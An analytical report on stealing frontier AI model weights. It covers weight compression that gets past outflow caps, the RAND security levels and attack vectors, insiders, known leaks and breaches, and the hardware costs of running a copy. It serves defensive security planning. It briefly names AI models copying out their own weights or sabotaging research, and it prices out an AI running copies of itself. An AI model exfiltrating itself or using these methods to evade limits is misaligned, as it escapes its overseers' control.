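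| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11× | 48.5 |

(The paper's own results table seems to have its labels for low and high compression the wrong way round. The pairing here follows its text.)

The best result is for Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits. The paper calls it 16-fold compression with a 1.6 percent loss, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold, and the loss is 1.6 percentage points. Retraining took 1 billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the text used to train the original. As a control, the researchers gave the same retraining to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6, no better than guessing. So the knowledge survived in the compressed weights and was not simply retaught.

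MMLU may understate the damage, though. The researchers also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text, and its error rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This scale is logarithmic, so the increase means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third. A model can lose that much and still answer most of the exam questions it used to get right. Neither measure tests the ability to complete long programming tasks, where small errors can add up, and that ability is among those a thief might want most.

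Qwen2-7B did much worse. At 1.52 bits, its score fell by 22 points, nearly half of its lead over guessing, even though it was compressed less than the smaller model, which shrank 14-fold. The difference may be because the researchers retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model. These results don't show how a fully retrained 7-billion-parameter model would have scored, let alone one with a trillion parameters.

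The evidence for a larger model is only indirect. Brown and colleagues suggest that Meta's Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, because the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights stayed very small. They lacked the resources to evaluate the compressed model fully, so no one has shown that it works at that level of compression. When they compressed and retrained Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, its quality began to fall quickly at around 0.5 to 0.6 bits per parameter.

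The main evidence that larger models compress better comes from the same measure of weight error. Within the Pythia family, the error at a given number of bits was lower for larger models. Part of that trend could be an artefact, because larger models tend to have smaller weights, which produce smaller squared errors even if compression is no better in relative terms. If the trend is real, though, size would protect large models somewhat less. For example, if a model with ten times the parameters needed only half as many bits for each, its compressed file would be five times as large instead of ten.

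For now, 14-fold compression is a reasonable pessimistic assumption for planning, but 160-fold compression is speculation. In the 160-fold case, at 0.1 bits, Large 4 would occupy 13 GB and take little more than a day to transfer under a cap of 10 GB a day. The 14-fold figure starts from 16 bits, so applying it to a file already at 4 bits would count some of the saving twice. Compressing Kimi K3 from 4.25 bits to 1.15 would shrink its 1.5 TB file less than fourfold, to about 400 GB.

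A thief would also have to repair the model. If Mistral trained Large 4 on 10 trillion tokens, and the same one seven-thousandth of the training text were enough to repair it, the repair would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far less than the 3 × 10²⁴ for the original training. But the small model's result may not carry over to one with 700 times as many parameters.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, too little to matter against a 14-fold reduction. They also considered changing the stored weights at intervals without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces taken at different times would not fit together, but found that an attacker could largely undo this. They favor a watermark, a hidden mark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Adding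 it to one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is far less than the billion tokens used to repair Qwen2-1.5B, and they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark could help an investigator trace a theft, but it does not slow the transfer.

### Compressing the answers as well

Defenders can respond to compression of stolen weights by compressing the legitimate text and lowering the cap to match. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of compressing the text. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. They report each result as the ratio of compressed to original size, counting the original at about 17 bits per token.

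The simplest method preserves every word. The sender and receiver each use a small language model to predict the text, and the software uses fewer bits for likely words than for unlikely ones. An ordinary open-weight model compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size, and versions tuned to particular topics compressed it to 0.09. When the software had to infer the topic from the user's prompt, as it would in practice, the figure was 0.10.

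A second method has the large model rewrite its answer as briefly as it can before the software compresses it. This brought the ratio to 0.039 on competition mathematics, or 0.034 when the researchers kept the most compressible of ten rewrites. The user no longer receives the original wording, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test whether the shorter answers were as clear or as useful for learning.

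In the most ambitious method, a small model outside the secure area (Claude Haiku in the experiments) attempts the user's problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The software only has to send Opus's ten answers, one bit each, because an identical copy of Haiku running on Opus's side can reproduce the questions. The compression ratios ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0037.

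Much of the improvement in Haiku's answers came without help from Opus. Rinberg and colleagues ran the same procedure with Haiku answering its own questions, which requires no bits from Opus. The table gives the percentage of problems Haiku then solved, out of those that it had first got wrong and Opus could solve.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 |
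| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Opus's answers beat Haiku's own by more than two points on only three of the eight tests, one of which had just 12 problems. On AIME, Opus's answers made the results worse. The experiment also favoured Opus by giving it the correct solution to use while answering. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains. Haiku still failed most of the problems in this group on every test except number theory, so customers would lose much of the large model's advantage over the small one.

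The less extreme methods could still significantly affect a cap. The next table uses the earlier estimate of 3.5 TB of text a day for OpenAI's API. It assumes that all the traffic compresses as well as the test material did and, as a worst case, that an intruder could use the whole outflow.

| Form in which answers leave | Outflow needed per day | Time for 2.1 TB | Time for 150 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
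| Plain text | 3.5 TB | 15 hours | 1 hour |
| Compressed, every word kept (0.10) | 180 GB | 12 days | 20 hours |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed (0.039) | 70 GB | 30 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers (0.0037) | 6.6 GB | 316 days | 23 days |

Compressing the text losslessly roughly cancels the thief's gain from compressing the weights. The 2.1 TB file takes 15 hours to leave among uncompressed answers, and the 150 GB file takes 20 hours among compressed ones. To slow the theft further, a service as busy as OpenAI's would also have to split its cap among many groups of machines or check its outputs closely enough that an intruder could use only a small share of them.

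The software that unpacks the text also has to calculate exactly the same probabilities as the software that packed it, and small numerical differences between chips can garble everything after the first mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the process at intervals to contain the errors, but they do not consider the problem solved. They also warn that the same methods would help an intruder who wants proprietary text instead of weights, because more of it would fit under any given cap.

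## Judging who could obtain the weights

How long it takes to transfer the weights matters only if a thief can read them. That depends on how capable the attacker is and how well the developer and its partners guard each copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research organisation RAND, provides a framework for judging both. The study drew on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights (“attack vectors”) in nine categories. It also defines five classes of attacker and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5.

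### Attacker classes and security levels

Each security level takes its definition from the attackers it should stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, the standard security of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
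| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits enforced by hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network (except for production use), eight layers |

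The classes describe operations rather than organisations. According to RAND, a leading state can carry out more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, but even the most advanced states seldom mount top-priority ones. An analyst therefore has to consider how badly a state wants a particular model as well as which states have the skill. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, describes a top-priority operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

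RAND's experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each of the 38 vectors was for each class of attacker. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even without reaching them. Eight vectors appeared infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company can therefore be well protected against criminals and still have no defense against some state attacks.

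The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but much less about states. RAND warns that its assessments may understate the threat, partly because only some attacks become public. The scores also date from 2024, and AI has since made some attacks easier. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with few resources. An analyst who uses the 2024 scores should probably assume that each class of attacker is now slightly more capable.

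### Which attacks a large file slows

RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, because a copy of several terabytes is easier to notice or block. This helps only when the thief has to move the file over a network the defender monitors. RAND did not rate its categories by file size, so the last column below is an inference from how the file would leave.

| Category (number of vectors) | What the attacker does | Does file size matter? |
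|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Uses software flaws to run commands on the developer's machines | Yes, on a watched network |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Takes over a legitimate account | Yes, on a watched network |
| Undermining access control (4) | Defeats the system that checks permissions | Yes, on a watched network |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finds a misconfiguration, another way in or a less protected copy | Little, if no outflow limit covers that copy |
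| AI-specific attacks (5) | Exploits AI software, or reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers | Varies, and not at all for distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaches isolated systems, taps connections or picks up stray signals | A great deal for stray signals, little for tapped transfers |
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Enters the premises or tampers with equipment | Little |
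| Supply chain (3) | Goes through a supplier, its software or a partner | Little, if the partner holds a full copy |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes, blackmails or plants a person, or obtains approved access | Depends on what that person can carry out |

The first three categories contain 12 of the 38 vectors, and in all 12 the intruder is limited by how fast data can be moved out. If the usable outflow is 10 GB a day, copying out the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes 52 days.

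Someone standing next to the machine does not face that limit and could copy the same 525 GB to a portable drive in seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A model ten times as large would take 70 minutes and perhaps a second or third drive, which would hardly prevent the theft. Guards, searches and rules about devices do far more to stop this thief than model size does. SL3 includes frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders and unauthorized devices, and SL4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

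Size also gives little protection when the developer itself moves the file. When a company sends its weights from one data center to another, it is already transferring the whole file, so an eavesdropper only has to record the traffic. Encryption prevents this unless the eavesdropper can also get the key. Keys and passwords are small enough to fit under any limit on outgoing data, and so is a model's design, which RAND notes an engineer can memorize and take with them. These can't replace the weights, but a thief may need them to reach or use the weights.

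RAND's experts disagreed strongly about outflow limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and reduce productivity very little, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The experts may have disagreed partly because some had a remote intruder in mind and others an insider. RAND warns that investing in defenses against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

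### Serving a model creates more copies to guard

A developer could keep the weights of an unused model in one room, but serving a model to customers requires a complete copy in the memory of every group of chips that runs it. In the examples in Mistral's model card, Large 4 runs on eight chips, so a provider that used 8,000 chips in groups of eight would have a thousand copies in memory. It would also keep copies in storage so that machines could reload the model after a failure.

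Copies in the same building share the same guards and network, so the number of separately protected places matters more than the number of copies. RAND lists five kinds of place to protect: training systems, research systems, internal use, the public service, and other organisations' premises where the developer lets them run the model. If each of n places has the same independent chance r of losing the weights in a year, then

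$$\text{chance of at least one loss} = 1-(1-r)^n$$

If r is set at 1 percent for illustration, the chance is 1 percent for one site, about 10 percent for ten and about 40 percent for fifty. Real sites also tend to share software and flaws, so their losses are less independent and the overall chance is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

Sites also differ in security, and a thief can choose the least secure. Suppose the developer of a closed model the size of Large 4 limits usable outflow from its own site to 10 GB a day, but lets a cloud partner run the model on machines with an open 1-gigabit connection. The 4-bit file would take 52 days to leave the developer's site and 70 minutes to leave the partner's. If the developer is at SL3 and the partner at SL2, the model is in practice protected at SL2, however much the developer has spent. RAND's benchmark for SL3 therefore requires suppliers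 to be as secure as the developer.

Researchers from the security company Wiz spent a year trying to break into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, which store or run other organisations' models. They succeeded at all three and reached customers' private models, data and code, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The barriers between customers were too weak. The providers have since fixed those flaws, but customers had relied on barriers that they did not build and probably could not inspect.

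### Insiders

Employees, contractors and partners' staff may already have the access that an outsider would need to gain. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that covers them, and it groups them with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

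Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary or impractical. Under the formula for sites, if each person who can copy the weights without help has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a year, 20 such people create a yearly risk of 0.2 percent and 1,000 create one of 9.5 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely varies with what an outsider would pay. Developers can reduce the risk without cutting off researchers by letting them use the model through software that does not expose the file, or by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations.

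Two recent criminal cases show that insiders are a concern at leading developers, though neither is publicly known to have involved weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee who had been arrested on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. On 13 October the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The Indian Express reports that a member of the Saudi royal family, with whom he kept in touch, had tried to hire him for a new AI company. These are allegations, and an audio recorder cannot copy a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. If they are true,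 however, they show that someone inside a leading laboratory was willing to spy on it.

An AI model can also behave like a disloyal insider. Thiergart and colleagues include models that might sabotage research or try to copy their own weights out among the threats they consider. Most defenses against states would also hinder such a model, but the first draft has no measures designed specifically for this threat.

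### Where protection stands in 2026

No developer can credibly claim SL5 yet. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not achievable, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but being named in it does not imply endorsement.

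The standard starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It calls for a network with no outside connections, where the weights are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only approved software. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. Only people with the highest level of internal clearance may enter the secure area without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

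The hardware limit in this design works only if the model file is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers will need other controls where it is not. They suggest keeping the outputs small by processing them inside the enclave, for instance by removing a model's written reasoning before sending its answer.

Several parts of the plan may not work as intended. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the feature that keeps a model's memory private depends on the computer's main processor, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to defeat the protection. Chip makers also do not promise to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they do not know whether connections between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state.

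The design best suits a laboratory that uses its strongest model mainly for its own research, which is the case the standard puts first. The isolated network has no publicly accessible parts, so a chatbot with millions of users could not run on it. A developer could protect a model at SL5 during testing but lose that protection when it opened the model to customers.

Developers' claims are more modest and do not exactly match the levels on RAND's scale. Anthropic does not claim that its AI Safety Level 3 protections defend against the most capable states or insiders with standing access, so the claimed protection falls short of both SL5 and a full SL3. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and states, but that statement does not specify what level of security the company has achieved.

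Some people who have worked at OpenAI think that effort came late. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had begun warning about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one holds no weights. It now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one source said that an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. The complaints mostly concern research secrets, which would help someone rebuild a model. They are weaker evidence about how well OpenAI protected its weights, although a company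 that was careless with its secrets may have been careless with its weights too.

Public standards are also incomplete. NIST, the US government's standards agency, is still developing AI security guidelines that cover model weights. Until such standards exist and outsiders check compliance, analysts have to rely largely on what developers choose to disclose. For planning, they can reasonably assume that a top-priority state operation could obtain the weights of any widely served model, and that protection against criminals and insiders varies by developer.

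### Known leaks and breaches

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, appeared on the open internet. In January 2024, somebody posted a model under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed the leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

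In both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so an outflow limit at its own data center would not have prevented the leaks. The files were also small by present standards. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at 16 bits, less than a tenth of Kimi K3's 1.5 TB. But larger files would probably have leaked too, because the recipients needed a complete copy for the work the developer had invited them to do.

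The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 were closer to ordinary theft. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In the first breach, which the company discovered on 6 October, an intruder used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. For a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" could mean models still in training or files with parts missing. On 24 October an intruder reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the affected data included model weights.

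| Case | What got out | Size | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | A family of Meta models | Up to 65 billion parameters (130 GB at 16 bits) | Shared with researchers, then posted online |
| Miqu, January 2024 | A compressed Mistral model | 70 billion parameters (about 35 GB at 4 bits) | An early customer's employee |
| Fireworks, early October 2026 | Some customers' incomplete models affected | Not public | Internal credentials |
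| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Model weights affected, owners not public | Not public | An outside cloud provider |

Neither Fireworks breach is known to have exposed a leading closed model. Fireworks also serves open-weight models, so some of the weights may already have been publicly available. The breaches matter more as evidence of the risk of relying on partners. Intruders reached customers' models first through Fireworks, which the customers had trusted, and then through a company that Fireworks had trusted.

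### Why the public knows of so few thefts

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026, in an article about letters from the US congressman Ro Khanna, that few cases of weight theft are known. The Fireworks breaches became public later, but known thefts of frontier model weights remain few. This may be because developers protect weights well, because few capable attackers want them, or because thefts go unnoticed or unreported.

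Some evidence suggests that the leading laboratories protect their weights well. Several intruders have reached other parts of their systems, with no public sign that they reached weights. A hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2023 but, according to OpenAI, got only into company-wide chat channels. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's shared code store, which OpenAI says contains no weights. In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral Systems said that it had hacked into Anthropic and read channels where staff discussed sensitive model details, while Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records. The companies may guard weights more closely than conversations, but the intruders may also not have been looking for weights, and most of the reassuring details come from the companies themselves.

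Low demand for weights explains much of the record of criminal theft from AI companies. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders in the first breach belonged to a well-known, financially motivated group. Fireworks connects its breaches with a wave of attacks in which criminals resell access to victims' AI accounts, which they can do without chips of their own. Anyone who wants weights can legally download strong ones, such as those of Large 4 or Kimi K3. A thief who stole the best closed model would gain only its advantage over these, and would need to find hardware to run it.

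States can afford the hardware, and they may value a small lead in cyberattack or AI research far more than a criminal would. Thiergart and colleagues expect the incentive to grow as models become able to automate AI research. A lack of criminal interest today is therefore weak evidence about the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

The lack of known state thefts is also weak evidence that none have happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing, and a state that runs a stolen model in private has no reason to reveal it. RAND reports that most advanced attackers remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. If each theft by a state had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there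 would be a 59 percent chance that none of five thefts did. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the files, which a spy would avoid doing.

Even a company that is investigating a breach can take weeks to learn what the intruder accessed. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks at first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, but later revised its account to include access to incomplete models. The revision came on 9 November, about five weeks after the company discovered the breach.

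Low demand is probably the main reason criminals have stolen so few weights. Poor detection could be hiding several thefts by states, and the public record would look the same if there had been none. A developer can get better evidence about its own systems by having a team try to steal the weights, a test RAND includes at SL4. If the team succeeds and nobody notices, the absence of past alarms is no reason to think that only the developer has the weights.

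## Working out the hardware needed to run a copy

Someone who has the weights of a large model, whether stolen or downloaded, still needs a computer that can run them. Producing any output mainly requires enough memory. Running the model at a useful speed also requires fast memory, and serving thousands of users or agents requires hundreds of servers. For Mistral Large 4, the cost ranges from about $40,000 for a few desktop machines to about $50 million a year for a fleet of 10,000 agents.

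### Fitting the model into memory

The machine's memory has to hold the weights and the key-value cache, a record of the text in progress. For each earlier token, an attention layer uses a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to the newest one, and a value, which carries the information it contributes. Recalculating the keys and values at every step would waste a great deal of work, so the software stores them:

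$$\text{cache bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value, and the heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. An illustrative model with 60 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 0.25 megabytes (MB) per token, or about 25 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. Large 4 can handle a million tokens at once, according to News.at, and would need about 246 GB to do so if it had these dimensions. Some newer models store a compressed cache and need much less.

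Lautier puts Large 4's official 4-bit file at about 610 GB, more than the 525 GB the simple formula gives. The table shows how much text different machines could hold in memory alongside that file if each token takes 0.25 MB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, and its B200 has 192 GB.

| Machine | Total memory | Left after the weights | Text it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Mac Studio with 512 GB | 512 GB | Too small | None |
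| Four B200 chips | 768 GB | 158 GB | 640,000 tokens |
| Two Mac Studios with 512 GB, or four with 256 GB | 1,024 GB | 414 GB | 1.7 million tokens |
| Server with eight H200 chips | 1,128 GB | 518 GB | 2.1 million tokens |

Real machines hold somewhat less because the operating system and the calculation also need memory. Precision makes a large difference too. The 8-bit version of Large 4 takes up 1.05 TB, leaving only 78 GB in the H200 server, enough for three texts of 100,000 tokens.

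Desktop computers appear in the table because a Mac's graphics chip can use nearly all of the machine's memory, while an ordinary gaming card has only its own, much smaller memory. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter open-weight model that it had adapted to Macs with Apple's help. Its 4-bit version takes up about 493 GB, but Apple's engineers say it does not fit on one 512 GB machine once working memory is added, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026). Two machines linked by cable can run it.

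Stronger compression lowers the requirement further. Lautier reports that Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models, offers Large 4 in 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits and 233 GB at 1 bit. Any of these versions would fit on a single 512 GB Mac Studio, but nobody has published measurements of how much quality they lose.

A model can run on a machine with too little memory to hold it, because software can leave most of the weights on a storage drive and read them as needed. If the drive delivers 7 GB per second and each token requires reading 24.5 GB of weights, a token takes 3.5 seconds and an answer of 20,000 tokens takes about 19 hours. This is too slow for most purposes, but someone with one important question could wait for the answer.

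### How fast one copy can write

The chip rereads the active weights for every token. ASCII.jp's *アップル新型Mac、ローカルAI界隈で話題になったワケ* explains that this repeated reading is why owners of desktop machines pay so much attention to memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second. For a single user, the ceiling is

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active parameters}}$$

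Large 4's 49 billion active parameters take up 24.5 GB at 4 bits each. A machine that reads 800 GB per second can therefore produce at most about 33 tokens per second.

A conventional model that used all 1.05 trillion parameters for every token would have to read 525 GB per token, so the same machine would generate only 1.5 tokens per second. It would also do about 21 times as much arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore much faster and cheaper to run than a conventional model with the same total number of parameters, but there is just as much data to copy and store.

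Precision can affect speed more than file size. Leaving the always-active parts of Large 4 at 16 bits instead of 4 adds only about 6 percent to the file, but it cuts the maximum speed by more than half. The chip has to read those parts for every token, so the data read per token rises from 24.5 GB to about 55 GB.

| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling, all weights at 4 bits | Ceiling, always-active parts at 16 bits |
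|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 273 GB per second | 11 tokens per second | 5 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra (2025) | About 800 GB per second | 33 | 15 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra (2026) | 1,200 GB per second | 49 | 22 |

Running Large 4 takes several of these machines, and linking them adds memory but not necessarily speed. If each machine holds a different set of layers, the machines work one after another, and the maximum speed is the same as for one machine. If each holds a slice of every layer, they can all read from memory at once, but they have to exchange results many times for every token, and the connection between them can limit the speed. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that four M3 Ultra machines ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 25 tokens per second over a fast type of link and 5 over a standard one.

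Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits its maximum speed on one M3 Ultra is 50 tokens per second. The four linked machines reached half of that. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, which gives a maximum of 57 tokens per second on one M5 Ultra. *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* gives Apple's figure of more than 36 tokens per second for four Mac Studios. If that figure refers to Muse Spark Open, it is about 63 percent of the maximum. At the same fractions of its own maximum, Large 4 would write between 11 and 31 tokens per second on linked M5 Ultra machines, depending on the precision of its always-active parts. An agent would then need 11 to 30 minutes to write 20,000 tokens.

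Software can exceed the ceiling by having a small, fast component propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. One reading of the weights can then yield more than one token, and the gain depends on how often the proposed tokens are right. Software also affects how close a machine gets to its limits. In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, switching to a better-adapted program and a version of the weights made for Apple's chips tripled the speed at which a Mac Studio generated text with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai.

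When a chip reads a prompt, it can process many tokens together each time it reads the weights, so the limit is arithmetic instead of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Nvidia DGX Spark systems fused with M3 Ultra Mac Studio*. Desktop machines are weak at this step. With the longest texts in Tom's Hardware's tests, a Mac Studio took 10 to 25 minutes to read the prompt for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while two DGX Sparks with better software took less than five. An agent that keeps reading new files would often have to wait before it could write anything.

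### What the machines cost in 2026

Desktop computers that can run a very large model became much more expensive during 2026 because of a worldwide memory shortage. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option a year later, then brought it back on the newer Mac Studio in autumn 2026 at a starting price of $22,299. TechRadar calculates that Apple's charge for the extra memory rose from $9.62 to $37.26 per gigabyte. At those rates, enough memory to hold Large 4's 610 GB file would have cost about $5,900 in 2025 and costs about $22,700 now.

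Two of the 512 GB machines cost $44,598 in total. Four 256 GB machines provide the same total memory for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports delivery times of 13 to 15 weeks. Nvidia's small machines have also become expensive. Dell's equivalent of the DGX Spark, with 128 GB, now costs about $10,000.

Renting avoids the purchase and the wait. Erdil's 2024 estimate of GPT-4o's size assumed $3 an hour for an H200. At that rate, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour, $576 a day or about $210,000 a year. The server could be rented for 66 days for the price of four 256 GB Mac Studios. The shortage may have raised rents since then, which would raise every rental figure below in proportion. But a thief who rents has to put the stolen weights on someone else's machine and leaves a record of payment.

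If a server costs $400,000 to buy and $24 a day in electricity, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about two years of constant use. A company or government with steady work might buy, while someone who needs the model for a week would rent.

| Set-up that can hold Large 4 | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Four Mac Studios with 256 GB | $38,000 | Engadget |
| Two Mac Studios with 512 GB | $44,598 | TechRadar |
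| Rented server with eight H200 chips | $24 an hour | Erdil's assumed rent |
| Owned server with eight H200 chips | $400,000 and electricity | Illustrative assumption |

For a legitimate user, none of these is an economical way to get a small amount of text. Four Mac Studios running continuously at 36 tokens per second would generate 3.1 million tokens a day, which cost about $6.50 to buy from Mistral. Ignoring the charge for reading prompts, the machines would take 16 years to pay for themselves. People buy them for other reasons, such as keeping documents private, and a thief could not buy the text from a legitimate service without being identified.

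### Running the model for many users

The ceiling above applies when the chip serves one user, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. An H200 can read 4.8 TB per second, so it takes about 5 milliseconds to read 24.5 GB of weights. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.1 milliseconds. Batching uses the idle time to compute many users' next tokens from a single read of the weights.

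Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to get the full benefit, because different users' tokens are routed to different experts. If the router spread tokens evenly, a batch of 22 tokens would use about half of Large 4's 128 experts in each layer, and a batch of 100 would use nearly all of them. Beyond that, adding a user hardly increases the number of weights the server has to read. But each user still needs a separate cache, so the number of users a server can handle often depends on how much text each has in progress.

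The cost of running 10,000 agents continuously can be estimated from a few assumptions. Each agent has 50,000 tokens in progress, and their cache takes up 12.3 GB at 0.25 MB per token. The H200 server has 518 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 40 agents with a little to spare. At each step, the server reads the caches and about 72 percent of the experts, some 940 GB in all. Its eight chips can read a combined 38.4 TB per second, which limits each agent to about 40 tokens per second. Allowing half of that for reading prompts and for exchanges between chips leaves about 20 tokens per second for each agent.

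| Quantity | One server | Fleet of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | 8 | 2,000 |
| Tokens written per second | 800 | 200,000 |
| Rent per day | $576 | $144,000 |
| Rent per year | $210,000 | $53 million |

Sharing the server brings the cost to 60 cents an hour for each agent, compared with $24 an hour for a single agent using the whole server. The costs would be the same if an AI agent ran copies of itself, regardless of who paid.

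Buying the same output from Mistral would cost a similar amount. The fleet writes 17.3 billion tokens a day. If the agents read ten tokens for each one they write, Mistral's prices come to about $157,000 a day. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, similarly calculates that a cluster running earlier Mistral models would have to process between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day to undercut the online service, more than the cluster can handle. The main reasons to run one's own copy of an open-weight model are therefore control and privacy.

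The estimate depends heavily on how much text each agent is working with. At 100,000 tokens per agent, a server could hold only about 20 agents, and the bill would double. Compressing the cache would lower the bill. So would linking servers in pairs, because each pair could share one copy of the weights and serve about 130 agents. The fleet would then need only about 155 servers, though each agent would run slightly slower.

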